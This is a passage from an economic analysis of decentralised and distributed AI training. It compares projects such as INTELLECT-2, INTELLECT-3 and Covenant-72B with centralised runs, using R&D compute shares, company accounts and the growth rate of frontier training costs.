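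INTELLECT-2 was only slightly better than QwQ-32B, the model it started from. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on the 2024 mathematics competition and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a programming test, but fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on a test of following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to QwQ-32B's extensive earlier training. The experiment therefore shows that strangers' machines can supply usable attempts, but provides little evidence of how well the method improves a model.

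TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches INTELLECT-2, a 32B reasoning model trained across the globe* (2025), a summary of an interview with the company's chief executive, puts the cost at about $100,000. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 150 H100s for the two weeks of experiments. We can't tell from this figure whether the company saved anything, because there is no centralised run of the same training to compare it with. The figure also excludes what Alibaba spent on QwQ-32B.

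### INTELLECT-3 in one cluster

Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster for its next, larger model. INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, has 106 billion parameters, of which it uses 12 billion for each token. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) report in *INTELLECT-3* that the company built it from a base model by the Chinese developer Z.ai, using 512 H200s joined by 400-gigabit links. The work took two months, including experiments. If the company used all the chips throughout, it used about 750,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.5 million at $2 per chip-hour.

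The software was still asynchronous. Whenever new weights were ready, the machines paused, loaded them and continued their unfinished attempts, so a single attempt could be generated by several versions of the model. The software discarded any attempt generated by too many versions. As soon as the attempts at one task were finished, the machines began another.

Senghaas and colleagues note that the machines producing attempts ran as independent servers and could have been spread across several clusters. Bandwidth would have been a serious obstacle with the methods used for INTELLECT-2, because INTELLECT-3's weights take up 212 gigabytes at 16 bits each and would take about 48 minutes to send at INTELLECT-2's average speed. AuroraRL's approach could cut this to less than a minute if the share of weights that changed at each step were as small as in Ruan and colleagues' tests, but those tests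 only covered models with up to 14 billion parameters.

The training chips would have needed fast links in any case. Senghaas and colleagues explain that the slowest connection limits the whole trainer, so they tested the network before every run and removed machines with faulty links. A company that already has to rent a fast cluster for training can produce the attempts there too and avoid managing hundreds of outside machines.

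Prime Intellect still uses the distributed approach. The cloud provider Nebius reports that the company produces attempts on every cluster available to it, including machines it hasn't reserved, and then gathers the attempts for centralised training. Prime Intellect also sells its methods to others, and in May 2026 it made Lab, a managed training service, generally available.

### Synthetic data

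Producing synthetic data, which is training text written by a model, is even easier to distribute. The model's weights don't change, so each machine downloads them once and can return its results at any time. In Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 project, scattered machines used pipeline parallelism to run a model together. INTELLECT-3's programming tasks drew heavily on the resulting data, so even a model trained in a single cluster can benefit from work done on scattered chips.

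### What frontier companies could save

Leading companies rarely publish how much of their training computation goes into reinforcement learning or synthetic data, so the effect on a frontier model's cost is uncertain. If reinforcement learning made up a tenth of the total cost of training, a 20% saving on it from cheaper chips would lower the total by 2%. If it made up half, the total would fall by 10%. The 20% figure is between the savings for RLBoost's 14-billion-parameter model at spot discounts of 50% and 75%.

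Frontier companies can get this saving from their own machines. Wu and colleagues point out that large clusters usually have unused chips set aside for online services. If those chips cost nothing extra to use, a dollar would buy nearly twice as much training for RLBoost's 14-billion-parameter model.

Using an open network would also require these companies to share their models' weights with strangers, because every machine that produces attempts needs a copy. INTELLECT-2's participants downloaded the complete model after every update, which was no problem because Prime Intellect planned to give the model away. A company that sells access to a secret model can keep the weights private by using its own machines, where it also doesn't have to check for cheating.

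Some commercial developers already spread reinforcement learning over several sites. Ruan and colleagues cite Composer 2, a model with about a trillion parameters from the programming software company Cursor. Cursor trained it on AI chips in three regions and ordinary processors in four, because no single region had enough capacity for the trainer, the machines producing attempts and the hundreds of thousands of simulated environments in which the model practised. This arrangement also let training continue when some of those services failed.

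## How much of a model's total cost distribution can reduce

Cheaper chips for a training run lower a developer's total costs only in proportion to what it spends on that run. Most of its spending goes on experiments, staff, data and the computers that serve customers. Final training runs took less than a quarter of even the R&D compute spending at each of the three companies that Epoch AI has examined.

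### Final runs and R&D compute

Denain and Wu of Epoch AI compared what OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai spent on R&D compute with the estimated cost of their final training runs. The spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, come from the prospectuses for their January 2026 share listings in Hong Kong. The OpenAI figure comes from press reports.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Final runs' share | Implied cost of final runs |
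|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs by taking each model's training computation from Epoch AI's database and converting it to dollars. They included models released up to a quarter after the spending period, because companies pay for training some months before release. A final run here includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

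They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for MFU, price and any training computation the developer hadn't disclosed. Each repetition used the same price and the same MFU for every model, since market conditions affect all of a company's runs at once. An error in either therefore shifts the whole total and doesn't average out.

MiniMax's share is the least certain. A large part of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the company's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu call this figure a lower bound because they could remove Hailuo's final runs from the calculation but not the experiments behind them.

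They also give inconsistent MFU ranges for reinforcement learning, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. Reinforcement learning would cost about three times as much at the middle of the lower range as at the middle of the higher one, so the final runs of models that relied on it heavily could be noticeably more expensive than the table shows. Z.ai's figure covers only the computing that the company bought from others and leaves out its own machines.

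None of this is likely to make final runs the largest item in OpenAI's R&D compute spending, since they would have to cost five times as much to reach half of it. Their share may even have fallen in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose to about $9 billion.

Anthropic's figures for 2026 allow a rough check. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) quotes the company's chief science officer as saying that most Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. At Denain and Wu's prices and pretraining MFU, 10²⁶ FLOP costs between $120 million and $560 million. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year, most of it on R&D.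 One run of that size would use at most 3–12% of the half-year's R&D compute. The total for all final runs depends on how many models Anthropic trained separately and how large the biggest were.

### The rest of the company's bill

R&D compute is only part of what an AI company spends. Epoch AI broke down the spending of three companies, using the two Hong Kong prospectuses and press reports about Anthropic.

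| Share of operating expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing to serve customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

The Anthropic column is out of date because it relies on projections from December 2025, before the company published accounts for its planned IPO. Those accounts show 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition*, 2026) and an operating loss of more than $8 billion (Almazora, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, 2026). These figures imply costs of about $12.6 billion, 30% more than Epoch AI's total. If R&D compute was still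 $4.1 billion, as the press reported, it made up about a third of costs.

Computing has since grown to more than half of Anthropic's costs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Operating costs were therefore $17 billion, of which computing made up $8.9 billion, or 53%. Anthropic estimates that less than a third of that computing served customers. If R&D used two-thirds, R&D computing cost about $6 billion, or 35% of all operating costs.

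Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic's filing doesn't disclose how much it pays Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that Anthropic hadn't yet filed its contracts to buy computing from them. A company that buys on this scale probably pays less than the advertised rental price, but outsiders can't tell how much less, so they can't work out how cheap pooled chips would have to be to beat what Anthropic pays.

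### Chips, networks, energy and staff

Cottier and colleagues' 2024 breakdown of a model's cost is still the most detailed. They estimated how the cost of a final training run divides among kinds of equipment, then added the cost of staff and experiments for four models: GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

| Item | Share of a final run, on average | Share of whole development |
|---|---|---|
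| AI chips | 44% | about a quarter |
| Other server parts | 29% | 15–22% |
| Links between servers | 17% | 9–13% |
| Energy | 9% | 2–6% |
| Research staff, including equity | – | 29–49% |

The figure for cluster interconnect, the links between servers, is uncertain because Cottier and colleagues had no network bills from the four developers. They assumed that interconnect was 19% of the cost of every cluster, based on a reference design for NVIDIA H100 clusters. An expert they consulted suggested 10–20% for an older chip. The 9–13% range mostly reflects differences in how much of each model's cost was hardware.

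Rental prices in 2026 lead to a similar estimate. Hyperbolic's 26% premium for fast links means that renting without them costs about 21% less. Electricity for an H100 is also still a small cost, at less than 3% of what customers typically paid to rent one in October.

Cottier and colleagues' 2024 estimate of the staff share has held up less well. They assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as its final run. At the shares Denain and Wu found, the multiple in dollars is about 4 at MiniMax, 8 at Z.ai and 10 at OpenAI. Experiments therefore account for more of the total cost than the 2024 breakdown implies, and staff for less. At MiniMax and Z.ai, staff of all kinds cost about a third as much as R&D compute. In the 2024 study, research staff alone cost from about 40% to nearly 100% as much as computing.

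### Two ceilings on the saving

A simple product gives the most that cheaper final runs could save:

Saving = final runs' share × reduction in their cost

If final training runs take 10% of R&D compute and distribution halves their cost, the developer saves 10% × 50%, or 5% of R&D compute. With the shares Denain and Wu estimated, the saving would be 4.8% at OpenAI, 6.2% at Z.ai and 11.3% at MiniMax. Even the 95% reduction 0G Labs advertises would save OpenAI only about 9% of its R&D compute.

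The saving is even smaller as a share of all costs. On the assumption above, R&D compute was about 35% of Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026. If final training runs were a tenth of that compute spending, halving their cost would have lowered the company's total operating costs by less than 2%.

Even a small percentage saving can be worth a lot of money to a large developer. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If two-thirds of that went to R&D, saving 5% of the R&D share would be worth about $330 million in three months, or about 200 times the estimated $1.6 million computing cost of Covenant-72B. But no decentralised run so far has come close to halving the cost, and Covenant-72B and Orion-100B probably cost more than the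 same work in a data centre.

The other limit on savings is what developers spend on networking. Eliminating the links between servers (interconnect), for experiments as well as final runs, would save 9–13% of development costs on the 2024 figures. The 2025 accounts give similar results. If interconnect is a fifth of R&D compute spending, it would be 9% of all expenses at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai.

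In practice a developer can't remove all of the interconnect. Each Covenant-72B peer needed eight chips joined by fast links, and a larger peer would also need links between servers. Training with less interconnect also takes more computation. If interconnect is 19% of a cluster's cost, removing all of it leaves 81%, so the saving disappears once the run needs 1.23 times as much computation (1 ÷ 0.81). In its largest test, with 16 workers, SparseLoCo needed about 1.2 times as much.

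The two savings overlap, so a developer can't add them together. If the final run is 10% of R&D compute, interconnect accounts for only about 2 of those 10 percentage points, and the saving from any method that halves the cost of the run probably already includes them. The rest of the network saving has to come from experiments.

### Running the experiments on scattered chips

Supporters could reply that these ceilings are too low because experiments can use cheap chips too. Experiments and other research work account for roughly 80–90% of R&D compute, and many of them don't need to exchange data with one another. If half of R&D compute moved to chips that cost 21% less because they lacked fast links, the developer would save about 10% of the total, twice as much as it would save by halving the cost of the final run.

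Some of this work, such as generating synthetic data, suits scattered machines. Small training runs that fit on eight chips in one machine don't need links between servers either.

The experiments that guide a large run are often bigger, such as the four parallel runs on 256 chips each for Olmo 3. The developers could have put the four runs in different cities, but each site would still have needed 256 chips with fast links, at the usual premium. Splitting each run over slow links would avoid that premium, but it would require a low-communication method such as DiLoCo, which changes how the model learns. The best learning rate or batch size under DiLoCo may not be the best for the centralised run that follows.

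Research also uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu note that experiments lose time to failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. An idle hour costs less on a cheaper chip, which favours pooled hardware, but machines with different owners are likely to fail more often and need more attention. A 21% discount is cancelled out if the same experiments take 27% more chip-hours, even before counting the time researchers spend waiting for results.

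Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle for leading companies. Denain and Wu argue that if most of the spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns this could reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. Experimental results are therefore what a company has most reason to protect, and running the experiments on strangers' machines would expose them.

Some of the work now also depends on unreleased models. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research took about 12% of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI agents that write code and analyse results don't need fast links to one another, but they need access to the company's code and usually to its best model. Anthropic would therefore have good reason to keep them on machines it trusts, wherever those are.

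Small experiments that fit on one machine don't need distributed training. A centralised developer willing to run them elsewhere can rent cheap machines from any provider and get the same saving.

The possible savings are larger for developers that skip most experiments. A company behind the frontier can learn from published papers, train on another model's outputs or copy a method that has already worked, so final runs might account for more of its budget. If they accounted for half of R&D compute costs, halving the cost of final runs would cut the total by 25%. Denain and Wu found mixed evidence that final runs take a larger share at such companies. MiniMax devoted a larger share to them than OpenAI did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern.

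### Data

None of these breakdowns lists data separately. Developers may pay publishers for licences, people to write and grade examples, and specialists to build training environments, which are simulated tasks that a model can practise on and software can score. For MiniMax and Z.ai, any such spending must be in Epoch AI's "other" category, unless the companies used their own employees or computing. That category makes up 27% of expenses at MiniMax and 15% at Z.ai. It also includes items such as marketing, so these purchases account for at most those shares and probably much less.

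Legal claims can cost more than training. BestHub's *Anthropic Files Confidential IPO Prospectus, Targeting a Trillion‑Dollar Valuation* puts Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books at $1.5 billion, the largest copyright settlement in US history. That is about three times the estimated cost of all of OpenAI's final training runs in 2024, and more than a third of what Anthropic reportedly spent on R&D compute in 2025. The settlement is a poor guide to the price of data in general, because it resolves a dispute over how the company obtained books. A developer that had licensed the same books might have paid far less, or been unable to license some of them.

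Data costs depend on what the developer wants the model to learn, not on where the chips are, so including them makes any saving from distribution a smaller share of the total. If data adds 20% to a $100 million budget, a $5 million saving falls from 5% of the budget to 4.2%.

Decentralised projects mostly avoid paying for data by using open datasets. Macrocosmos trained Orion-100B on fineweb-edu-score-2, a public collection of web pages. But centralised developers can also train on open datasets, as the makers of open models such as Olmo 3 do, so this saving doesn't come from decentralisation. Free access to a dataset also doesn't guarantee that the people who wrote the text agreed to its use.

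Open participation makes some paid data harder to use, because in data parallelism every peer needs its share of the training text. A publisher that licenses articles to one company may not let it pass them to anonymous participants, and a company that has paid experts to write examples would be giving them away by sending them to peers. A permissionless network therefore has a practical reason to stay with public data, even if it could afford better data.

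It is hard to say how much this lowers quality. Covenant-72B's data were good enough for it to roughly match K2. The choice of text matters, though, since Covenant-72B's MMLU score rose by nearly five points after training switched to a richer mixture of text for the last 1%. By the conversion used earlier for DiLoCo, 1% more training computation lowers the loss by less than 0.05%, so nearly all of that gain must have come from the text or the training schedule.

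The disadvantage may be larger in reinforcement learning, where a developer needs tasks and a way to score them. Software can score answers in mathematics and programming cheaply, and INTELLECT-2 was trained on both. The model improved slightly in those subjects but became a little worse at following instructions. Training a model for office work or medicine requires more expensive environments and expert graders, which a project without revenue would struggle to fund.

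Training on another model's answers, as Prime Intellect did when it fine-tuned INTELLECT-1, can replace a great deal of paid human work. Denain and Wu cite a more disputed case, in which Anthropic said that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But this method works equally well for a model trained in one data centre, and it tends to keep the copier behind the model it copies.

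### Engineering and failed runs

Training over the internet needs software that centralised developers mostly don't have to write. Macrocosmos's account of its first year illustrates the effort. The company began work on IOTA in April 2025 and two months later opened the network to the public to train a 15-billion-parameter model. Cruz writes that the system "fell over almost immediately" because of overload and attacks by participants.

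Macrocosmos then returned to a much smaller model and tested it from August 2025 to April 2026. The engineers rebuilt every part of the code and made training roughly ten times faster. Before starting Orion-100B, they ran about 750 experiments on models with up to 21 billion parameters. Cruz says that they could almost certainly have trained a 100-billion-parameter model six months earlier, but that a later, faster run would already have overtaken it.

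Staff probably cost more than the computing for the main series of tests, which cost roughly $450,000. Macrocosmos doesn't publish its payroll, but Cottier and colleagues use a median of $330,000 a year for an AI researcher or engineer, including equity and taxes. At that rate, ten people would cost $3.3 million a year, about twice the estimated computing cost of Covenant-72B.

Whether such an investment pays depends on how much training it will improve:

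Runs needed to break even = development cost ÷ saving per run

Suppose a network costs $3.75 million to develop, including tests, and saves 20% on runs that would otherwise cost $1.6 million. Each run saves $320,000, so it would take 12 runs to recover the development cost. OpenAI would recover the same sum by saving less than 1% of what it spent on final runs in 2024. The fixed cost of better software therefore favours the largest developers, which can also use methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo in their own data centres.

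Centralised runs fail too, and Cottier and colleagues include failed attempts in their estimate of development computing. Decentralised runs have additional problems because the organiser doesn't control how many machines take part. INTELLECT-1 was set back when machines left, and Covenant AI had to extend its training schedule when participation fell short. The Covenant-72B run lasted about three months longer than its training rounds alone. Staff have to supervise the run during such delays, and five people at $330,000 a year each cost about $400,000 over three months, a quarter of Covenant-72B's estimated computing cost.

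### Replacing the model

Developers have to recover these costs before customers switch to a better model. A new version doesn't always need a new pretraining run, because the developer can train an existing base model further. Denain and Wu therefore count a shared base only once. 0G Labs also avoided a new pretraining run by adapting Alibaba's Qwen.

Cheaper pretraining saves a smaller share of the total cost when several versions of a model share one base. Suppose pretraining costs $100 million and later training costs $25 million for each version. Four versions with a new base each time cost $500 million, and halving the cost of pretraining saves 40% of that. If all four share one base, they cost $200 million, and the same discount saves 25%. Sharing a base also shifts more of the spending to reinforcement learning, which is easier to distribute than pretraining.

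Companies can also change how they divide effort between the stages of training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI put more effort into the later stages for GPT-5 because the market was moving quickly and a larger training run would have taken too long. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs for its next flagship model once it had worked out how to use more computation in the later stages.

Speed affects the value of a run as well as its cost. If a model would be useful for 12 months before something better replaced it, finishing three months late would leave nine months of use. A run that was 20% cheaper but three months slower would then cost about 7% more for each month the model was useful.

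## How the savings compare with the growth of frontier spending

A developer that cuts the cost of one training run may still pay more for the next, because the largest runs cost several times more each year. At the latest rate, halving the cost of training would offset only about seven months of growth.

### How fast training costs have risen

Cottier and colleagues studied models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023. They selected 41 that ranked among the ten largest by training computation when they came out. They charged each final run for electricity and for the value its chips lost during the run. The hardware cost is approximately

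Cost = value of one chip × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

The factor of 0.32 corresponds to a chip losing about 28% of its value in a year as better ones appear. With 8,760 hours in a year, a chip worth $30,000, including its share of the server and network, would cost about $1.10 an hour.

By this method, the cost of the largest runs grew 2.4-fold a year (90% confidence interval: 2.0 to 2.9). Epoch AI, which ran that study with Stanford researchers, reported a higher rate on its dashboard in November 2026.

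| Measure | Growth per year | Period | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of final runs (2024 study) | 2.4× | 2016–2023 | Ten largest models at release |
| Training cost (dashboard) | 3.5× | Not stated | Not stated |
| Training computation (dashboard) | 5× | Since 2020 | Five largest language models |
| Chip performance per dollar (dashboard) | 1.49× | Since 2023 | All spending on AI chips |

The dashboard's figures are roughly consistent. If computation grows 5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation as it did the year before, costs grow about 3.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49).

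The 2024 study found slower growth partly because it covers earlier years and a wider range of models, including the board-game system AlphaZero. A list of the five largest language models tracks the leading companies more closely. Cottier and colleagues also had to estimate what Google's TPU chips cost to make, because Google didn't sell them at the time. Excluding the models trained on TPUs raises the growth rate to about threefold a year.

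The chip figure also depends on the period measured. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

The choice of rate matters more over longer periods. In five years, costs would rise about 80-fold at the older rate and 525-fold at the newer one.

### The projected billion-dollar run

Cottier and colleagues also projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They started from GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and cost an estimated $40 million. Growth of 2.4-fold a year for 3.8 years gives $1.1 billion. The ends of their confidence interval for the growth rate give $560 million and $2.3 billion.

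The best-documented large run since then is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025. Epoch AI estimated its cost in two ways and got $490 million each time. One estimate used rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour. The other added chip depreciation to the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the inflation-adjusted cost of the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database. By July 2026 the record was about $400 million, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, and Grok 4 probably still held it.

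| Date | Expected at 2.4× a year | Expected at 3.5× a year | Most expensive known run |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $310 million | $740 million | $490 million |
| July 2026 | $740 million | $2.6 billion | About $400 million, after inflation |
| January 2027 | $1.1 billion | $4.7 billion | – |

Grok 4 cost more to train than projected, and training costs grew 2.9-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. A year later, the highest known training cost was below even the slower trend.

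That doesn't show that costs have stopped rising, because companies now disclose less. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that it had limited data on closed frontier models released since early 2025. A company may have done a more expensive training run whose cost outsiders can't estimate.

There is some evidence that growth in final training runs has slowed. Anthropic's chief science officer has said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's total. That doesn't rule out a much larger Claude model, though, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected a single run to cost close to $1 billion as early as 2024.

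Existing data centres could support a run of that size. At $2 per H100-hour, $1 billion buys 500 million H100-hours. The largest site on Epoch AI's dashboard, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s and could supply those hours in two weeks.

### What AI companies spend on computing

Company accounts are more recent than most estimates for individual models, and they show no slowdown. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. This spending grew about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026.

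At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $4.5 million an hour on computing and infrastructure. That would cover the estimated $1.6 million computing cost of Covenant-72B in 21 minutes.

These totals include the cost of experiments and of running models for customers, as well as training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between R&D and serving customers in 2025. If R&D took two-thirds of Anthropic's third-quarter bill, as assumed earlier for the first half of the year, and final training runs took a tenth of the R&D share, those runs cost about $660 million, or 7% of the bill. That sum would cover several models, so it doesn't show that any one of them cost $1 billion to train.

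The totals also depend on how a company buys its computing. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of the quarter's computing under short-term contracts. The company says such computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under multi-year contracts. It plans to switch to long-term capacity as new data centres open.

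Anthropic doesn't disclose the price difference between short-term and longer-term computing contracts. If short-term computing cost 25% more, switching to longer-term contracts would have saved $1 billion in the quarter. Halving the $660 million cost of final training runs would have saved $330 million. For a company this size, negotiating better contracts may save more than finding a cheaper way to train its final models.

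### Turning a saving into months

A one-off saving lowers the cost of every later run by the same proportion, but doesn't slow the growth. The time until the cost returns to its old level is

Months = 12 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − saving)) ÷ ln(growth per year)

where the saving is a fraction of the cost. For a halving at 3.5-fold growth, this is 12 × 0.693 ÷ 1.253, or 6.6 months. A $500 million run would cost $250 million under the new method, and the run that a developer wanted seven months later would cost about $500 million again.

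| Saving | Growth of 3.5× a year | 2.4× a year | 1.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 months | 0.7 months | 1.2 months |
| 20% | 2.1 months | 3.1 months | 5.0 months |
| 50% | 6.6 months | 9.5 months | 15.7 months |
| 90% (tenfold cut) | 22.1 months | 31.6 months | 52.1 months |
| 95% | 28.7 months | 41.1 months | 67.7 months |

The slowest rate, 1.7-fold, is about how fast the largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending, according to Epoch AI. If a limited supply of chips slowed the leading AI developers to that pace, a given saving would offset more than twice as many months of growth as it does now.

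Even the 95% cost cut that 0G Labs advertises would offset less than two and a half years of growth in frontier spending at the current rate. Better-supported savings are much smaller. A discount of about 20%, typical of chips without fast links, would offset two months of growth, and only if slow connections didn't make the run less efficient.

A developer that halves its training costs still pays half of what it would otherwise have paid, whether seven months or seven years later. If a run next year would have cost $1 billion, the developer saves $500 million. But to keep the cost of its largest runs level, it would need to halve its costs again every seven months.

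The effect on a whole company is even smaller. Halving the cost of OpenAI's final training runs would save about 5% of its R&D compute. Even a 5% saving on OpenAI's entire computing bill, which triples every year, would offset 17 days of growth.

### Why cheaper training may raise spending

Developers may also respond to lower prices by training larger models. If the price of computation halves, a developer that buys 1.5 times as much spends 25% less, one that buys twice as much spends the same, and one that buys three times as much spends 50% more.

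Economists call the last case the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) applies the idea to AI, reporting that the cost of computing is falling but use is growing faster, so total spending keeps rising.

AI companies' accounts fit Axios's description of how much people use AI models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion because customers used its models more.

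The evidence for training is weaker. At the dashboard's rate for chips, a run of fixed size becomes about a third cheaper each year, but the cost of frontier runs has grown 3.5-fold. Cheaper chips may have encouraged some of that growth, but developers also had far more money. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 12-fold in a year, so it could have afforded larger runs even if chip prices had stayed the same.

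Long-term contracts make it harder for a company to reduce its spending when training becomes more efficient. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. If a new method halved the computing needed for a training run, Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips it had reserved, and would probably use them for a larger run, more experiments or more customers.

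The method would still let developers train a better model for the same money. If it halved the price of computation, a developer with a fixed budget could use twice as much. The computation used in frontier runs doubles in about five months at 5-fold annual growth. By the scaling law used earlier for DiLoCo, doubling computation lowers a model's loss by about 3%.

A shortage of chips would weaken the case for low-communication methods inside a large company. A method that needs 1.3 times as much computation may save money when cheaper chips are plentiful. But if the company can't buy more chips, the extra computation takes up capacity the company needs for other work. Distribution would still help if it let the company use chips that were otherwise idle or unavailable.

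Smaller developers could respond differently. A university with $1 million to spend would probably spend all of it at either price, but at the lower price it could train a model with twice the computation. Groups that couldn't previously afford a run might also start one. Total spending on training could therefore rise even if no frontier company changed its plans.

### Other reasons the same model gets cheaper

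Distribution also competes with other ways of lowering the cost of a given ability. At the dashboard's rate, better chips alone halve that cost in about 21 months. Chips improve in steps, so a developer that trains just before a new generation arrives may miss most of the gain.

Better algorithms have probably helped at least as much as better chips. The cost of matching GPT-2 fell about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and January 2026. If chips became 1.3 to 1.5 times more cost-effective each year, better algorithms, data and software account for the remaining factor of about 1.7 to 1.9. This division is rough and based on one small model that researchers have worked unusually hard to make cheap to reproduce.

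When the cost of a given ability falls 2.5-fold a year, it halves in about nine months. A developer that only wants to match an existing model could therefore save as much by waiting nine months as by finding a method that halves the cost today. A frontier company can't wait without losing its lead.

Delays during a decentralised run are expensive for the same reason. Covenant-72B took about 180 days, although its training rounds needed about 81. If costs were falling 2.5-fold a year, the cost of an equally good model would have dropped by about 22% during the extra 99 days, roughly the same as the usual discount for chips without fast links.

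A third way to save money is to train on a stronger model's answers, as Prime Intellect did when it fine-tuned INTELLECT-1. This can save developers behind the frontier a lot, but someone must first pay to train the stronger model. It saves little for the company that already has the best model.

The price of using AI has fallen faster than any of these figures. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has dropped about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. That rate doesn't apply to training. A developer may spend more on training to produce a small model that is cheap to run, so the price of use can fall while the cost of training rises.

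Decentralised projects can also use newer chips, better algorithms and other models' outputs. These improvements help both kinds of training equally, but they keep lowering the price that a decentralised run has to beat.

### The price to beat

DeepSeek-V3 is a useful benchmark because its developer published the chip-hours. Its final run in 2024 cost about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each dollar therefore bought 5.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, twice what Covenant-72B's contributing peers got at mid-2026 prices.

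At the much lower chip prices of early March 2026, Covenant-72B would have done better on this measure, but it used newer chips. It would still have been far less capable. DeepSeek reported an MMLU score of 87.1% for its base model, compared with 67.1% for Covenant-72B, although the two teams may have run the test differently.

A decentralised run that matched DeepSeek-V3 in December 2026 would also have to beat a price below $5.6 million. Two years of chip improvements at the dashboard's rate would reduce the cost to about $2.5 million. If the whole 2.5-fold annual fall seen for GPT-2 applied, the cost would be about $0.9 million. Rising chip rents in 2026 probably cancelled part of the gain for developers that had to rent.

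More recent centralised models set a similar standard. The final training runs for a whole year of Z.ai's models cost an estimated $27 million in total, so no single model's final run cost more than that. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 on a Z.ai base model in one cluster for about $1.5 million. Another project could start from the same base model and do the reinforcement learning on scattered chips. It would save money only if it matched INTELLECT-3's results for less than $1.5 million, or for less than the same work would now cost in one cluster.
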